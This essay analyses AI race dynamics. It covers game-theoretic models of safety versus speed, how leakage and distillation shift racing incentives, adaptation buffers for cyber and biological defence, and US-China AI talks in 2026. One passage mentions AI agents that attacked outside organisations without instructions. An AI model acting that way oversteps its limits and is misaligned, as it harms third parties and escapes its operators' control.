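Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability c between 0 and some maximum μ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest score:

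- score = c − s

The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The runner-up could draw level by cutting its safety to s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. It would then get s − Δ from winning, instead of the s(1 − e) it gets by letting the leader win. The leader takes as many precautions as it can without making that gamble worthwhile:

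- leader's safety = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

Leakage lowers Δ. It also lowers e, because a country that loses the race gets much the same technology a few months later. In this example, the result depends on which falls faster:

| Situation | Δ | e | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leakage | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Leakage halves the gap but not the prize | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
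| Leakage halves both | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Leakage halves the gap and cuts the prize by three-quarters | 0.3 | 0.25 | 1 | 0% |

Leakage makes the race safer only if it reduces the value of winning by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. If a company profits from a model only while it is ahead, halving its lead roughly halves the value of winning, and the risk stays the same. The value can fall much faster when the winner needs time to benefit from the lead. If a new weapon takes six months to build and deploy, cutting a lead from eight months to five removes most of the reason to race for it.

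Fast diffusion would not make winning less valuable if the first country with self-improving AI could permanently stop everyone else from building it. The loser would never get the technology, however much had leaked before. With a smaller lead and just as much to gain from winning, the leader would take fewer precautions. The argument that fast diffusion favours cooperation is therefore weakest for people who think a short lead could be decisive, who are also the people its proponents most need to persuade.

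Some evidence suggests that people behave as the model predicts when they fall behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. A laboratory game is very different from a national AI programme, but the result suggests that the pressure to take risks comes partly from a player's position in the race, as well as from its taste for risk.

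A laggard may be most dangerous when it is close behind but not level. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*'s model, a highly hostile laggard near the leader's level cuts corners to gamble for an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. A weaker or less hostile laggard doesn't use the risky technology until it has caught up. If this is right, leakage could raise the risk by turning a distant laggard into a close one, then lower it again if the laggard catches up fully. Distillation tends to produce close laggards, because the model being copied is always at least one release ahead of the copy.

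### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that ignorance makes the race safer. Take two teams with capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1. Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Risk at e = 1 | Risk at e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

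A team that doesn't know where it stands in the race can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result, so it has less reason to cut them. Real developers have some idea of where they stand, because anyone can test a model that is on sale and outsiders publish rankings within days.

The model also assumes that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allow for luck:

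- chance that country 1 wins = e^(m × k₁) ÷ (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, k is a country's capability minus its safety level, and m is how decisive the race is. If one country's k is 0.3 higher than its rival's, it wins 57% of the time when m is 1 and 95% of the time when m is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety greatly improves a country's odds of winning.

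When countries learn a rival's capability, they feel less pressure to race if the gap is large, but cut their precautions drastically if it is small. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is larger, so public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is very decisive.

American scientists on the Manhattan Project worried about the safety of the bomb, but they didn't know how far Germany had got, which gave them a reason to put speed before caution. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail. Distillation could lead the leader to make a similar mistake, by rushing to stay ahead of a rival that would also slow down if the leader did.

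But leakage also gives information that agreements need. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady pace. Disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced company gets ahead of what safety research can handle, and it ends both companies' profits. If the risk above that threshold is a constant rate λ, the result depends on two cutoffs:

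- below (1 − g)(α − β), permanent pacing can't last and both companies race
- above (1 − g)α, racing everywhere is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is
- in between, either can happen

The speed of safety research, g, is a fraction of the companies' top speed. A company's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's. With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the risk cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The model doesn't include leakage, but copying plausibly lowers α, because a company gains less from progress that its rival soon shares. If α fell to 1.5, the cutoffs would drop to 0.25 and 0.75. In this case, which is the most favourable for the diffusion argument, companies facing a risk of 0.8 that might have raced or paced would now pace.

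In the same model, keeping a new AI system secret for a while makes pacing harder to sustain, because a company that breaks an agreement can build a larger lead before its rival notices and so gains more by cheating. Holding AI systems back from sale protects them from distillers, but it also removes one of the few ways a rival can check the company's progress.

### If every discovery reached everyone at once

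The economist Li Gan models the limiting case in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Laboratories in the model compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. They pass through a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its compute to use for making models more capable.

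| Situation | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five laboratories race | 15 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories race | 18 months | 75% |
| Three race, but speed matters half as much to who wins | 29 months | 49% |
| Two laboratories race | 28 months | 53% |
| Three compete, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 55 months | 12% |
| One common limit on research | 69 months | 6% |

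The 75% is a scenario Gan borrows from the AI Futures Project, not an estimate of the real risk, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the values themselves. Laboratories spend much less on capability research when arriving early does less to secure the prize.

If every laboratory published its findings immediately, they would all slow to the common limit without anyone enforcing it. No laboratory could get ahead, so none would have a reason to race. Each would also bear the whole risk that its research added, whereas laboratories working separately each count only their own share of that risk.

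Leakage through outputs is a poor substitute for this. It reaches rivals late, covers only models on sale, and leaves each company's methods private. With the numbers in Gan's model, a six-month head start still improves a laboratory's odds against a single rival by more than half. Leakage can also keep more companies in the race, and going from two laboratories to three raises the model's probability of catastrophe by 22 percentage points. The paper leaves out foreign rivals, so it doesn't show that leakage to China would slow anyone down.

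A slower race leaves more time for safety work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a model by Joe Carlsmith in which AI is safe only while its capabilities stay within the range developers know how to handle.

The risk of a shared catastrophe could also give governments a selfish reason to prefer a halt. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries that choose between pausing completely and racing with a 15% risk of catastrophe. The winner gains an advantage W, and everyone suffers a harm C if control is lost. In a crude version where one country is sure to win, racing is worthwhile only if 0.85W is greater than 0.15C, which means W must exceed about 18% of C. If diffusion halved W, half as large a C would be enough to make a halt attractive. But a government that puts the risk at 1% would still race for an advantage little more than 1% of C. Disagreement about the danger can therefore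 matter far more than how quickly capabilities spread.

### Who pays for the frontier

Copying could also slow the race by making it less profitable to lead. In an invented example, a model costs $3 billion to develop and sells for a year. It earns $600 million a month while it is ahead and $100 million a month once rivals have matched it. With a six-month lead it earns $4.2 billion, a profit of $1.2 billion, but with a three-month lead it earns $2.7 billion and its developer loses $300 million.

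If leaders invested less for this reason, followers would have less to copy and the whole frontier would slow down. But a company that earns most of its money while it is ahead has reason to release the next model sooner and spend less time testing it. It could also stop selling its best models and use them only for its own research. A government that wants AI for its army wouldn't be deterred by thin profits, and might pay for the next model itself.

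So far free-riding hasn't visibly discouraged investment. The world's AI compute kept growing quickly while Chinese companies were distilling on a large scale. Customers also pay for things that copying doesn't supply, such as access to enough chips to meet their demand. Free-riding could discourage investment more if copying became faster, but at present it does little to slow racing.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races are more dangerous when the eventual loser's precautions also affect the risk. Each country benefits from the other's caution, so each is tempted to free-ride on it. Diffusion makes this worse because it gives more developers models that could cause a disaster.

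### How long defenders have

The case for defence can hold even if racing continues, but only if defenders have enough time between learning that a capability is coming and facing attackers who have it.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance, while the performance effect lets each developer reach a higher level for the same money. In the paper's illustration, the company with the most compute is first to reach some capability X. A company with a moderate budget reaches X later, and by then both can train something better than X.

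This gives the leader's defenders an advantage, since they see X first and have stronger tools by the time others have it. Distillation reduces that advantage because followers get X sooner while the leader's best model doesn't improve. A better algorithm helps everyone who learns of it, including the leader, but a company at the frontier has no stronger teacher model to distil from, so it can only make cheaper versions of what it already has.

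Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time available to defenders an adaptation buffer. It begins when people can clearly foresee what attackers will be able to do and ends when the capability is widely available:

- adaptation buffer = date of wide availability − date of a clear forecast

If testers foresee a hacking skill three months before the first model has it, and a Chinese company publishes an open-weight model with the same skill seven months after the first model, defenders have ten months to prepare. If stopping distillation delayed the Chinese model by 3 to 6.5 months, the range estimated earlier, they would have 13 to 16.5 months. Better forecasting could also add time, without restricting anyone's access.

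Toner opposes trying to keep a dangerous capability out of everyone's hands indefinitely, because the cost of reproducing it keeps falling. She says that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Nuclear weapons were easier to control. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that nuclear controls were costly but at least partly enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Toner asks readers to imagine that a bomb needed less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough and inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

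She still supports short delays, and thinks chip controls are much more realistic for limiting who can build the most advanced models. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise treats adaptation as a complement to changing what AI can do or who can use it, and defines resilience as a society's capacity to adapt. Defending a lead and defending against attacks are therefore only partly in competition. A lead of some months gives defenders time to prepare, which helps only if they use it.

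### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected partners in April 2026 under the name Project Glasswing. The clearest reported result is a surge in security fixes to Firefox. Anthropic reported that result itself and had an interest in promoting the model. The number of fixes also doesn't show how many serious flaws remain.

How long the head start lasted depends on who might catch up. By 23 April, another American company was selling a model at about Mythos Preview's estimated level of general capability. But a company that sells access can refuse dangerous requests and close accounts, so this didn't give everyone the same hacking skill.

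Open-weight models matter more, because nobody can withdraw one after its release. Kimi K3, released in July, still couldn't take over the Chrome browser in the British and American tests, so the head start over open models lasted at least three months. If open models trail by six to seven months in cyber skills, as Barry estimated, an open equivalent would have been due in October or November. Forecasts by scaling01 for general capability suggest a date between late December and early March 2027. Together, these figures suggest a head start of six to eleven months.

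That is long enough to repair a browser that updates itself, but it may be too short for a hospital or a water company, whose old equipment might need testing, money or a planned shutdown first. Publishing a repair can also help attackers at first by showing them where the flaw was. The Chrome test, which started from known flaws, measured this kind of danger. Defenders gain little from finding a flaw early if most users are still running the old software when an open model can exploit it.

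Toner's suggestions for cyber defence reflect this. She would teach the operators of critical infrastructure what to expect, build the skills of the best models into widely used security software, and plan how to recover from a major attack. She offers these as examples and says she isn't an expert in cybersecurity. Recovery plans would be useful even if the buffer ran out, because a company that can restore its systems quickly suffers less from any attack.

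Early access also leaves out most defenders. A small software project that isn't a chosen partner has to wait for a public model, and the first one it can afford may be a free open-weight model. Diffusion therefore helps some defenders at the same time as it helps attackers.

### Where defence may be too slow

Biological threats are harder to defend against than software threats. A programmer can copy a software fix to a billion machines at almost no cost, but someone has to test, manufacture and deliver every dose of a vaccine. OpenAI's safety report on its Deep Research tool said the company's models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner quotes the report and concludes that the adaptation buffer for that capability had already begun.

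She suggests using the time for measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, and developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. None of these requires knowing which model an attacker used. Screening and stockpiling could start within months, but a universal flu vaccine has no certain date.

Open-weight models remove one existing defence. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns that when a model runs on someone's own hardware, no provider can detect misuse, enforce safeguards or check how people use its answers. A distilled model is especially suited to running on personal hardware if it is small and cheap to run.

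Attackers need materials, equipment and practical skill. This is the best reason to think that defence could succeed, and it also gives governments a way to intervene. If AI advice makes up for missing laboratory skill faster than governments can screen materials and prepare treatments, delaying the spread of the capability is much more valuable in biology than in software.

Toner accepts that adaptation may not always work. A new technique might suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Several dangers could also arrive within a few years of each other. She limits her argument to people who misuse AI. Society has long experience of adapting to dangerous tools, but none with machines that are more capable than people and act against them.

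### The talks of 2026

If diffusion favours cooperation, the effect should be visible in relations between the United States and China. The two countries have talked about AI repeatedly in 2026, with modest results. At the July meetings in Chengdu, China made no specific commitments on distillation.

During Xi Jinping's three-day visit to Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. President Trump ruled out going further, telling reporters that America was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop America's progress because America was leading.

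The presidents met again on 19 November at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes an hour of warm talk that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. The American rule on renting chips took effect the same day. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries had both objected to the rule, and that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks so that AI always stays under human control.

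An incident channel lets a government explain that an attack was an accident before the other side retaliates. This is especially useful after a year in which AI agents attacked outside organisations without instructions. But the channel does not set either country back in the race, so it is weak evidence that fast diffusion has made them more willing to slow down. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chips, and that easy results could build trust for the harder issues.

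Lack of trust is a large part of what makes cooperation difficult. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that would each stop if the other did, but suspect that the other would never stop. When trust is low, both race until disaster. When trust is moderate, they may stop at once or race to the end, depending on what each expects of the other. When trust is high, they almost certainly stop.

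Better monitoring doesn't always help in this model. If each company can quickly see when the other stops, it is tempted to let the other go first, and a modest improvement in monitoring can break an agreement that would otherwise have held. Only fast detection makes stopping safe for both. The paper suggests that the model may also apply to countries. If so, a president who says he will never stop makes his country look like the type that never does, and a channel for reporting accidents does little to correct that impression.

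### Whether strength or parity makes a better bargain

Anthropic expects a large lead to make China willing to negotiate, but Trump's remarks in September suggest it could make the United States less willing. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News. He put the American lead at a year to a year and a half, about twice what is usually measured. A leader who believes he is that far ahead sees little to gain from a deal, even if the weaker side wants one.

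Near parity gives both sides reason to fear losing, which should make them more willing to accept limits. But it also makes a small violation more valuable, because a few months of secret work could put the cheater ahead. And if talks fail and the race models are right, two close and hostile rivals will take the fewest precautions.

Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager take a position between these two. In the model in *The IAEA Solution*, the leader shares some of its discoveries, and in return the laggard gives up one kind of technology. They compare this to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. When the rewards for coming first are high, such a bargain can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. The leader needn't offer anything to a laggard that is too far behind to be a threat,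 and a laggard that is almost level has too good a chance of winning to accept the deal.

Sharing technology can persuade a laggard not to race when money can't. If the leader paid the laggard to stay out, the laggard would fall further behind until it could no longer threaten to race, and the leader could then stop paying. A laggard that expects this will refuse the money. Shared discoveries keep it close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks the deal.

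Leakage helps this bargain by keeping China close enough to have a credible threat, whether or not the United States agrees to share anything. But it also gives away part of what the United States could have offered, so the bargain would have to rest mainly on chips, as would a coalition's offer to other countries. A lead of six or seven months may well be within the workable range, though nobody has measured where that range begins or ends.

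Agreements between the US and China against third parties depend much less on the size of the gap in their AI capabilities. American and Chinese experts in a dialogue run by Brookings and Tsinghua University since 2019 have written about whether their governments could coordinate against the misuse of AI by non-state actors. The faster capabilities spread, the more both governments have to fear from criminals and terrorists, whichever country has the better models. The governments could warn each other of attacks or apply the same screening to orders for synthetic DNA without slowing their own AI development. Cooperating on cyber defence would be harder, because each government may want its own hackers to use the software flaws it would be asked to disclose.
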